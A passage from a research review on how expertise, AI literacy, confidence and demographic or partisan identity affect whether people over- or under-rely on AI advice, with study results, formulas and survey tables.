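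The advanced residents therefore did better than the beginners on both kinds of case. Both groups also rated their confidence in each estimate on a five-point scale. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the beginners' medians were 4 and 3. The advanced residents were better at discriminating between right and wrong estimates, since they trusted the AI more than the beginners did when it was right and less when it was wrong.

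The task may have made this easier than it would be in a clinic. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read a description of what the images contained, so they did not have to find anything themselves. Each group had only ten residents, and none of them judged cases without an AI estimate. But two of these three experiments measured whether experience with a task makes people reject good advice, and none of the three suggests that it does.

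### Physicians and language models

There is less evidence on physicians who use language models for diagnosis. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

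Under-reliance is an obvious explanation for why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them, but they may also have asked it poorer questions than the researchers did, or not consulted it on some cases. Average scores don't show whether a physician saw the right diagnosis and rejected it or never saw it.

In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians made the opposite error. A model's wrong advice misled them even though they had trained in AI literacy. Together the two trials suggest that physicians as a group are vulnerable to both errors, but the trials don't show whether senior physicians are more or less vulnerable than junior ones.

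Expertise may also change as people use AI. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Another change over the same period may explain the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. If the effect is real, long experience with AI could weaken the skill that lets experienced doctors notice its mistakes.

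### Skill, role and self-confidence

"Expert" can refer to measured skill (how often people are right without help), professional role (their job and training) or self-confidence (how often they think they are right). The tutors had the professional role but were no more skilled than the online workers. Long-serving radiologists probably rank above beginners on all three, so an experiment that compares the two groups cannot show which one affects their response to advice.

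Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured skill and confidence separately. They showed 160 photographs of faces to 732 people and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. Two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and the researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

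The researchers defined a participant's ability as the share of photographs that the participant placed on the correct side of 21 without AI. A participant's confidence in an answer was the probability they gave to the side they favoured, so someone who gave a 30% chance of being over 21 was 70% confident that the person was younger. Calibration then measures how closely average confidence matches accuracy:

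calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|.

The best possible score is zero, and someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time scores −0.15. About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

Access to the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gain was about 2.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability, since able people had less to learn. It was about 1.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration. By these estimates, people with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points, and people with high ability who misjudged themselves gained less than 3.

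Caplin and colleagues separated the photographs that the AI got right from those it got wrong, and found that confidence also predicted the direction of people's mistakes. Less confident participants lost more where the AI was wrong, and more confident participants lost more where it was right. Ability indicates how much a person could gain from advice, but confidence is a better guide to which error they will make when they use it.

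Caplin and colleagues could randomly assign the AI but not calibration, so some other characteristic of well-calibrated people might explain their larger gains. General intelligence does not seem to be the explanation, because the estimate barely changed when the researchers controlled for scores on a reasoning test.

The low-ability participants were also among the worst calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain did not know how much they needed the help. The researchers estimated that AI reduced the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

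### People who overestimate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) concluded from an experiment with 249 people that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on AI advice. Participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw advice that was right on four of every six questions, and answered again. After each batch of six, they estimated how many they had got right.

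The 101 people who overestimated their score on the first batch were the worst at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. When they had started with a wrong answer and the advice was right, they switched to it 27% of the time, which is severe under-reliance. The rate was 58% for people who estimated their score accurately and 65% for those who underestimated it. When the overestimators had started with a right answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer only 27% of the time, compared with 41% and 67% in the other groups.

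This result is partly circular. He and colleagues defined overestimation as a participant's estimate minus their final score, and the final score depends on how well the participant used the advice. People who reject correct advice and follow wrong advice will score badly, and will count as overestimating unless they realise how badly they did. In the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, 73% overestimated their score, compared with 11% in the highest-scoring quarter. Caplin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring confidence and ability on photographs that people judged without AI.

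He and colleagues also tried to correct people's views of themselves. Between the two batches, half of the participants received a tutorial that gave them the right answers and explained their mistakes. People who had overestimated themselves used advice somewhat better afterwards, though the improvement was not statistically significant, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made this group too sure of themselves, or put them off the AI by exposing its errors.

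Luck could produce the same pattern. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often been lucky, and those who overestimate it have often been unlucky. Both groups' scores should move back towards the average on the next six questions, with or without a tutorial. He and colleagues compared only the before and after scores of people who received the tutorial, without a comparison group of similar people who did not, so their results don't show how much of the change the tutorial caused. Among all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy on the second six questions.

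### Strong and weak quiz teams

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded how confident people were before they saw any advice. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and drafted AI systems as teammates. On bonus questions, each team's humans agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

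Strong teams tended to rely too little on the AI systems and weak teams too much, while mid-level teams came closest to the right balance. One strong team also lost points because it muted its AI teammates too often, which stopped them from answering on their own in another part of the game.

This fits the common summary, but the evidence is slight. Nine teams are too few to establish a trend, and both kinds of error were rare. When teams started with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt an available right one in 3.9% of cases, and when they started with a right answer, they abandoned it for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. These rates imply only about 11 over-reliance errors across all nine teams.

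When a team was confident in a wrong answer, it passed up a right answer from an AI 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% when it was unsure. When a team was confident in a right answer, it switched to a wrong one only 1.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was unsure, although the 8.8% represents just three mistakes. Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern, but here a team's confidence could change from one question to the next, so the same players could rely too little on AI for a question about music and too much for the next one about chemistry.

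Agreement from an AI teammate made confident teams especially unlikely to change their answers. On 21 occasions, a team was confident in a wrong answer, one AI teammate repeated it, and the other gave the right one. The team rejected the right answer on 17 of those occasions.

Confidence can also make people check an AI's work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those more confident in their own abilities reported doing more to evaluate and steer the AI's output. It also cites experiments in which people solved logic problems with a language model and overestimated their scores. In these experiments, the usual tendency for weak performers to overestimate the most shrank or disappeared. If AI makes it harder for people to judge how well they are doing, the confidence they report while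 using it will be a poor guide to their skill.

### Professional habits

People's profession can affect how they treat advice, apart from how good they are at the task. In one experiment on how much weight people give advice, Logg and colleagues recruited national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. These professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which directly explains why their forecasts were worse. Most of the other studies instead infer under-reliance from rejected answers or low scores.

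Other professional training seems to have a different effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified a military target in an imagined scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

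Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' training in military decisions and AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers earning a little course credit, so they might have done just as well on the day they arrived. They also answered the survey later than the public did.

Training does not prevent professionals from rejecting good information. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

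### When is an override a mistake?

The claim that experts under-rely on AI and novices over-rely on it is, at best, true only as a matter of degree. Among the experts, the tutors followed 70% of GPT-4's wrong verdicts, and the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Among the novices, the online workers rejected one in nine correct verdicts, and the junior residents made the wrong recommendation in more than a fifth of cases where the AI's estimate was right. The advanced residents contradict the claim outright, since they did better than the beginners both when the AI's estimate was right and when it was wrong.

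It also treats overriding an AI as a sign of under-reliance, which it is only when the expert is wrong. Suppose an expert and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question. The expert is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the expert is

h(1 − p) / [h(1 − p) + p(1 − h)].

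If the AI is right 80% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time will be right in 69% of their disagreements with it, and one who is right 70% of the time will be right in 37%. The first expert should usually override the AI and the second should usually defer to it, unless they have reason to think a case is an exception. An expert as accurate as the AI will be right in half of their disagreements. People and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so real disagreements will not match these percentages exactly, but how often an expert should override the AI still depends on the expert's accuracy.

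In the tutoring experiment, the tutors overrode about 21 of every 100 verdicts and were right on 6 of them. The online workers overrode about 13 and were right on 4. The tutors' overrides were therefore more frequent but no more likely to be correct. A radiologist who was more accurate than her software could override it as often as the tutors did and be right most of the time.

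## Does knowing more about AI correct trust?

Researchers use the term "AI literacy" for knowledge of how AI works and where it fails. It is different from expertise in the task the AI performs, since a radiologist can know a great deal about mammograms but nothing about the software that grades them. Schools teach AI literacy, and lawmakers have asked employers to teach it too, partly in the hope that people who understand AI will trust it about the right amount.

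Two competing accounts describe how knowledge of AI affects people's use of it. In the first, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot fall in between. In the second, the less people know about AI, the more open they are to using it. A short course for beginners could therefore make them rely on AI too much if the first account is right, but should make them warier of it if the second is right.

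### A curve that rises and falls

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the first picture on about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In each of ten rounds, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

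Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI on a three-part index. Two-fifths of the score is familiarity, meaning whether the person had heard or read about AI. Another two-fifths is experience, meaning whether they had programmed, and whether they had used a particular application and thought of it as AI. The last fifth is knowledge, measured by two quiz questions. The researchers gave knowledge less weight because the questions were so hard that only 25 of 9,016 respondents got full marks on both. The index therefore measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

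The table gives the predicted chance that a respondent switched answers after advice from the AI.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Whole index** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four curves rise and then fall, as the theory predicted, but the falling part of the index's curve rests on few people. If *b* is a respondent's score on the index, from 0 to 1, the fitted log-odds of switching are

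constant + 1.289b − 1.547b².

This curve peaks at a score of about 0.42. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the fitted curve only rises for most of the sample. The raw switching rates, however, turned down earlier, near the average score. The highest score was 0.86, where the formula gives a switching rate of about 19%. The 16% figure is for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached.

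A switch also counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve measures reliance, not error. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect conditions, so the AI was right about half the time. Respondents were hardly better, averaging 2.65 out of 5 in untimed practice rounds. Because both were close to guessing, someone who often followed the AI would have done about as well as someone who ignored it, and neither 25% nor 16% can be called the right amount of switching.

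Horowitz and Kahn report accuracy in one appendix figure, which shows what share of the switches between right and wrong answers were corrections. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, this share rose with background in AI from about 50%, roughly what random switching would produce, to nearly 70%. This is the best sign in the experiment that people with more background are better at telling good advice from bad. But few respondents had a strong background, and the figure leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it doesn't show how many good corrections they turned down.

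### Less knowledge, more openness

Most people expect those who understand AI to be keener on it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four surveys in which between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted this. The team also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, and all of them said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

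Tully and colleagues then found the opposite. They ran seven studies of receptivity, their term for people's inclination to use AI. The correlations below are calculated from their test statistics. A negative correlation means that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive.

| Study | Sample | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 27 countries | Agreement with favourable statements about AI products | −0.60 |
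| **2** | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| **3** | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| **4** | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| **5** | 1,000 online participants | The same statements as in Study 1 | −0.07 |
| **6** | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

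The correlation between countries is the largest but is the weakest evidence about individuals. The researchers measured literacy by AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, which describe a country's AI workforce more than its ordinary residents. The correlation weakened but remained when they controlled for life expectancy, education and income. In the other studies, participants took a test of 17 or 25 questions about AI, a much better measure of knowledge than two quiz questions. Their scores explained between 0.5% and 10% of the variation in receptivity.

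Tully and colleagues think people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI because it seems magical to them. When an AI tells a joke or writes a poem, someone who doesn't know how it works may feel that it has a sense of humour or emotions, and feel awe. Someone who knows about training data and pattern matching is less impressed. In Study 4, participants with lower literacy agreed more with statements such as that AI "seems like wizardry". These perceptions accounted for only between a tenth and a third of the link between literacy and receptivity.

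Low scorers wanted AI more than high scorers did, even though in Study 5 they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. A survey that asked only whether people believe in AI's abilities would have wrongly suggested that high scorers wanted it more.

The seventh study tested the magic explanation more directly. One group of participants considered tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The other group considered related tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's facts. People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI for the first kind of task, but people with higher AI literacy were more receptive for the second. So even in these studies, people who knew less about AI were not always more open to it.

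### What the reanalysis changed

Of the seven studies, only Study 3 asked which tools people had used. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed its data and reproduced the overall link. He then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps). About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant in the past six months, while for each of the other kinds, 65% to 78% had never used one.

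AI literacy did not significantly predict whether people used writing assistants (p = .387), but it did predict whether they had used the other tools (p < .001). Each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used one of those tools. From the low end of the literacy scale to the high end, the predicted chance of never having used one rose from 50% to 82%, while for writing assistants it rose from 27% to 35%. People with lower literacy had tried more kinds of AI, but there is little sign that they used writing assistants, the best-known kind, more.

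The null result for writing assistants depends on which control variables are used. When Inouzhe Valdes used those from the original study, including general readiness to adopt technology, the link for writing assistants became significant too (p = .010). People with higher literacy tend to be keener on technology, so an analysis that doesn't control for this may miss some of their reluctance about AI. He therefore does not treat the effect as zero, and concludes only that the link is larger and more consistent for the less common tools.

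Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on a literacy test and will also have a four in five chance of claiming to have used a rare tool, since only one of the five answers is "Never". The effect would be strongest for tools that hardly anyone uses. Participants in Study 3 had to pass an attention check at the start, but people can lose interest later. In Study 2, 42% of participants failed a check near the end, and failing it was weakly correlated with literacy scores. Excluding those participants didn't change the significance of the Study 2 result, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole link, but nobody has ruled it out for the rarer tools.

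The seven studies show who is inclined to use AI but not who over-relies on it, because none of them gave people wrong advice to see whether they would follow it.

### What happens when people are taught

Surveys also cannot show whether learning about AI changes people or whether those who learn about it were already different. Training experiments can distinguish the two, and a few have measured both over-trust and distrust.

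Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of Estonian high school to read one of two texts. The control group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group spent about four minutes reading a text that also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. All the students then attempted eight maths puzzles and were shown ChatGPT's answer to each, four of them right and four wrong. Rejecting an answer removed it as an option, so a student who rejected a right one could no longer solve the puzzle.

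In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

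The table compares how often the Estonian students accepted ChatGPT's answers with how often the French pupils accepted the suggested prompts. The discrimination scores (d′) for the Estonian students are rough because they are calculated from group averages.

| | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estonian control group** | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 |
| **Estonian students who read about AI's limits** | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 |
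| **French control group** | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.28 |
| **French pupils who attended the workshop** | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.53 |

The Estonian text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They rejected almost twice as many right answers as the control group (36.8% against 19.1%, p = .025), while the fall in over-reliance was too small to distinguish from chance. Puppart and Aru doubt that general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. It may have done, since with so few students the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. The text could therefore have lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally.

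The French workshop seems to have worked better. Pupils who attended rejected more of the bad prompts than the control group did, and accepted nearly as many of the good ones. When they did accept a bad prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct, and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3. However, the improvement in d′, which measured how well pupils told good prompts from bad ones rather than good advice from bad, was not statistically significant (p = .150). Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

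Earlier trials were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru describe two. In Morrill and Noetel's trial, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, and in Chiang and Yin's, a short warning that a system performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may treat the simulated systems in such experiments differently from ChatGPT. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn as evidence that people with more background in AI make fewer errors of both kinds, but a rate of switching can't establish that.

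Merely urging people to be sceptical of AI seems to do harm. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice deteriorated. Urging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer and two other aids for users of language models. The aids reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

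### Teaching people where a system fails

A lesson about AI in general gives people a reason to doubt every answer. To doubt only the answers likely to be wrong, they need to know where a particular system fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied lessons about such failures, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable".

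They judge whether a group of questions is worth a lesson by two numbers:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

They set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. In a set of school maths problems grouped by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. A user who had learned perfectly when to expect errors in that one group would have had no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. As models improve, there may be fewer simple rules to teach users.

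Such rules also make users give up correct answers. At an error ratio of exactly 0.5, a user who never consults the model on that kind of question loses two right answers for every wrong one she avoids. If she can't do the problem herself, she gains nothing from avoiding the wrong answer. This may be why teaching failure patterns to participants in Stringham and colleagues' user study made them better at anticipating the model's mistakes but didn't make them more accurate when they worked with it. Anticipating a mistake is still valuable for someone who can pass the question to a colleague or look up the answer.

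### Knowing and using what one knows

People who understand AI don't always apply that knowledge. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed an incorrect machine-learning recommendation even though they could usually do the task alone, had information indicating that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to interpret it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who completed a training exercise scored higher overall on an AI literacy scale than the control group (55.2 versus 51.4), but their scores for recognising persuasion by AI were not significantly different.

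Literacy does seem to help people use information about a system. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human resources managers interpreted recommendations from recruiting software. Showing them which features had mattered most improved their performance, but mainly among those with high literacy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found a similar divide among people looking for health information. Messages about the risks of language models brought the trust of people with low literacy closer to that of people with high literacy, but only the high-literacy group became more confident in deciding when to rely on the model.

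Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study in which people generally overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated more. If Caplin and colleagues' finding about face photographs applies here, overconfident people will reject good advice more often. But users who have let ChatGPT do the work may be confident in its answer rather than their own, and would then be more likely to miss its mistakes.

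### What the two pictures share

In both Horowitz and Kahn's curve and Tully and colleagues' line, people who know the most about AI take it up less readily than those who know a moderate amount, at least for tasks that seem to need human traits. But in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with more background in AI tended to trust it more, and in Tully and colleagues' studies, people with higher AI literacy considered it more capable and more ethical. Knowing more about AI may improve people's opinion of it while making them less inclined to give it their work.

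The disagreement is about people who know almost nothing about AI. In the first account they avoid it, and in the second they are its keenest users. Some of this conflict may arise because the studies measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents received advice whether they wanted it or not, while Tully and colleagues mostly asked whether people would choose to use AI. The two teams also measured knowledge differently, and different parts of knowledge can have opposite relationships with attitudes to AI. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that frequent users of generative AI judged its uses more acceptable, while people with more awareness of AI ethics judged them less acceptable. An index that gives two-fifths of its weight to experience could therefore be positively correlated with reliance even where a test of knowledge would be negatively correlated with it.

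The kind of task also matters. Identifying an aircraft from its features is more like checking facts than writing an opinion piece, and Tully and colleagues' seventh study suggests that people with more AI literacy will be more open to using AI for this kind of factual task. This fits the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where most of their respondents were, but not the fall at the end. Tully and colleagues fitted straight lines to their data, which would hide a rise followed by a fall.

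An experiment could show which account is right by giving the same AI literacy test to people at all levels of knowledge, including many near the bottom, and then giving them right and wrong advice on both kinds of task. Under the first account, acceptance should peak among people who know a little, while under the second it should be highest among the lowest scorers, at least for tasks that seem to need human traits. Either result could occur without any change in d′. In that case, knowledge would change how much people rely on AI without making them better at deciding when to rely on it.

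Horowitz and Kahn's data may already hold part of the answer. They recorded whether the advice was right in each of about 39,900 rounds with an AI adviser, so they could plot over-reliance and under-reliance separately against background. Training trials need more people. A trial like Puppart and Aru's, which had 36 students, would need about 530 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point fall in over-reliance. It could use fewer than 530 if each student solved more puzzles.

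## Which social and political groups trust AI more, and are the gaps growing?

Most training experiments involve too few people to compare social groups. Opinion polls reach thousands of people and record their sex, age, income and party, but pollsters rarely show people an AI's answer to see whether they accept it. They ask whether people worry about AI's effects, view it favourably, trust the companies behind it, trust its answers or use it. Only the last two questions bear on reliance, and neither shows who follows wrong answers or rejects right ones.

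People can be both anxious and excited about AI. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults, found that 61% felt anxious about the rise of AI and 48% felt excited about its possibilities, so at least 9% felt both. In the same survey, 55% disagreed that they trust AI tools to be accurate. The question closest to reliance comes from Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked how much of the time people think they can trust information generated by AI. Its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes trust as still low even though use had risen.

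Use is also a poor guide to trust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and asked the 51% who never use chatbots why. Distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45% of them, or about 23% of all adults. More cited a lack of interest (60%) or worries about privacy (54%), but people can have either reason and still believe that chatbots are usually right. A Navigator Research poll, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), found that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it anyway.

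### Sex, age and income

The table shows how many people in each group of the Pew survey ever use chatbots, and how many expect AI to have a negative or positive effect on society over the next 20 years.

| | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| **Women** | 47% | 43% | 11% |
| **Aged 18 to 29** | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| **Aged 30 to 49** | 61% | 39% | 17% |
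| **Aged 50 to 64** | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| **Aged 65 and over** | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| **Lower income** | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| **Middle income** | 49% | 42% | 16% |
| **Upper income** | 66% | 33% | 23% |

Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men use them daily, compared with 20% of women. Women are also more pessimistic about how AI will affect them personally. Among women, 33% expect a negative effect and 17% a positive one, while men are split almost evenly. About 35% of all men and 25% of all women think chatbots help their productivity, or roughly 70% of male users and 53% of female users.

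None of this shows that women rely too little on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country aircraft experiment, women seem to have changed their answers more often than men after advice from either AI or human aides, although that reading depends on how the researchers coded sex. A woman who expects AI to damage society may still accept its opinion about an aircraft, because the two judgements are largely unrelated.

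The youngest adults use chatbots the most and expect the most harm, even though non-users tend to be more pessimistic than users. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. A group with many users can still be pessimistic for reasons unrelated to use, such as worry about jobs. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence AI development moving too fast* (2026), young adults were more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe it would create economic gains for everyone.

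In the Pew survey, 29% of people aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect them, compared with 12% of those under 30. The older group also seems far less confident about using chatbots, with 6% very or extremely confident, compared with about 30% of the younger group. Much of this gap exists because so few older people use chatbots. Among users alone, the shares are roughly 26% and 45%.

Income is the only characteristic in the table for which heavy use and optimism clearly go together. People with upper incomes are the most likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (34%, against 17% of people with lower incomes). Asian Americans also combine use and optimism. Seven in ten use chatbots, and 41% expect AI to affect them positively, against 20% who expect a negative effect. Pew Research Center found that Asian adults still differed from other groups after accounting for sex, age,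 income and education, though its Asian sample included only English speakers.

These expectations are about who will gain from AI. A low-paid worker could correctly expect to lose from it and still trust a chatbot's answers. The limited behavioural evidence, such as the event-planning study, suggests that social groups differ less in how much they rely on AI than in their opinions of it. Reliance may differ more between countries, though the strong pattern Tully and colleagues found across 27 countries was in attitudes.

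### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Navigator's October survey found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, while among Republicans, 54% viewed it favourably and 39% unfavourably.

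The size of the party gap depends on the question. YouGov's May survey found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast, a gap of 9 points rather than 24. Independents are sometimes the most negative group. In Navigator Research's earlier survey, *Views of AI and Data Centers*, net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents.

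The parties agree on some questions about AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate it. In Navigator Research's October survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

Party differences in use are smaller, and at work they are reversed. In the Pew survey, 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots. In a Gallup panel of workers analysed in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Some of this gap could be because the parties' supporters do different kinds of work. Republicans seem slightly more open to using AI for political information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 54%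 of Republicans, 60% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to use it to learn about candidates.

Democrats use AI at least as much as Republicans do, although you might expect them to avoid it from their answers to YouGov's question about risks.

### Answers from the other side's chatbot

People may also distrust a chatbot because they think it favours the other party. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* and found that only Grok, the chatbot on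 the social network X, had changed much in response to shifting politics in Washington.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people reject correct answers from a chatbot with the opposite politics. The study used two fact-checking bots, both built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect that side's outlook. Both also had to cite fact-checking organisations where possible.

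The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a bot, and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone discussed four headlines with each of the two bots. In the second, participants chose one bot for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **True headline, verdict "true"** | +0.93 | +1.09 |
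| **False headline, verdict "false"** | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| **True headline, verdict "false"** | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| **False headline, verdict "true"** | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants moved toward the bot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. They partly resisted wrong verdicts of "true", which raised trust in a headline at most half as much as correct ones did. They did not resist wrong verdicts of "false", which lowered trust slightly more than correct ones did, perhaps partly because true headlines started with higher ratings and had further to fall. The bots made few mistakes, probably on unusually confusing headlines, so the rows of the table differ in their headlines as well as their verdicts.

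Political distance made little difference. In the first experiment, He, Horne and Nevo measured how far each participant's politics lay from the perceived politics of the bot and from the slant of the headline, both on seven-point scales. For true headlines, the estimated effect of one more step of distance from the bot was

0.099 − 0.051*h*,

where *h* is the distance from the headline. At *h* = 4, each further step away from the bot reduced the gain in trust by about a tenth of a point, which is small beside an average gain of 0.93. The loss appeared when a politically distant bot confirmed an unwelcome true headline. Distance from the bot had no detectable effect on false headlines, so Republicans and Democrats alike let the other side's bot talk them out of believing falsehoods.

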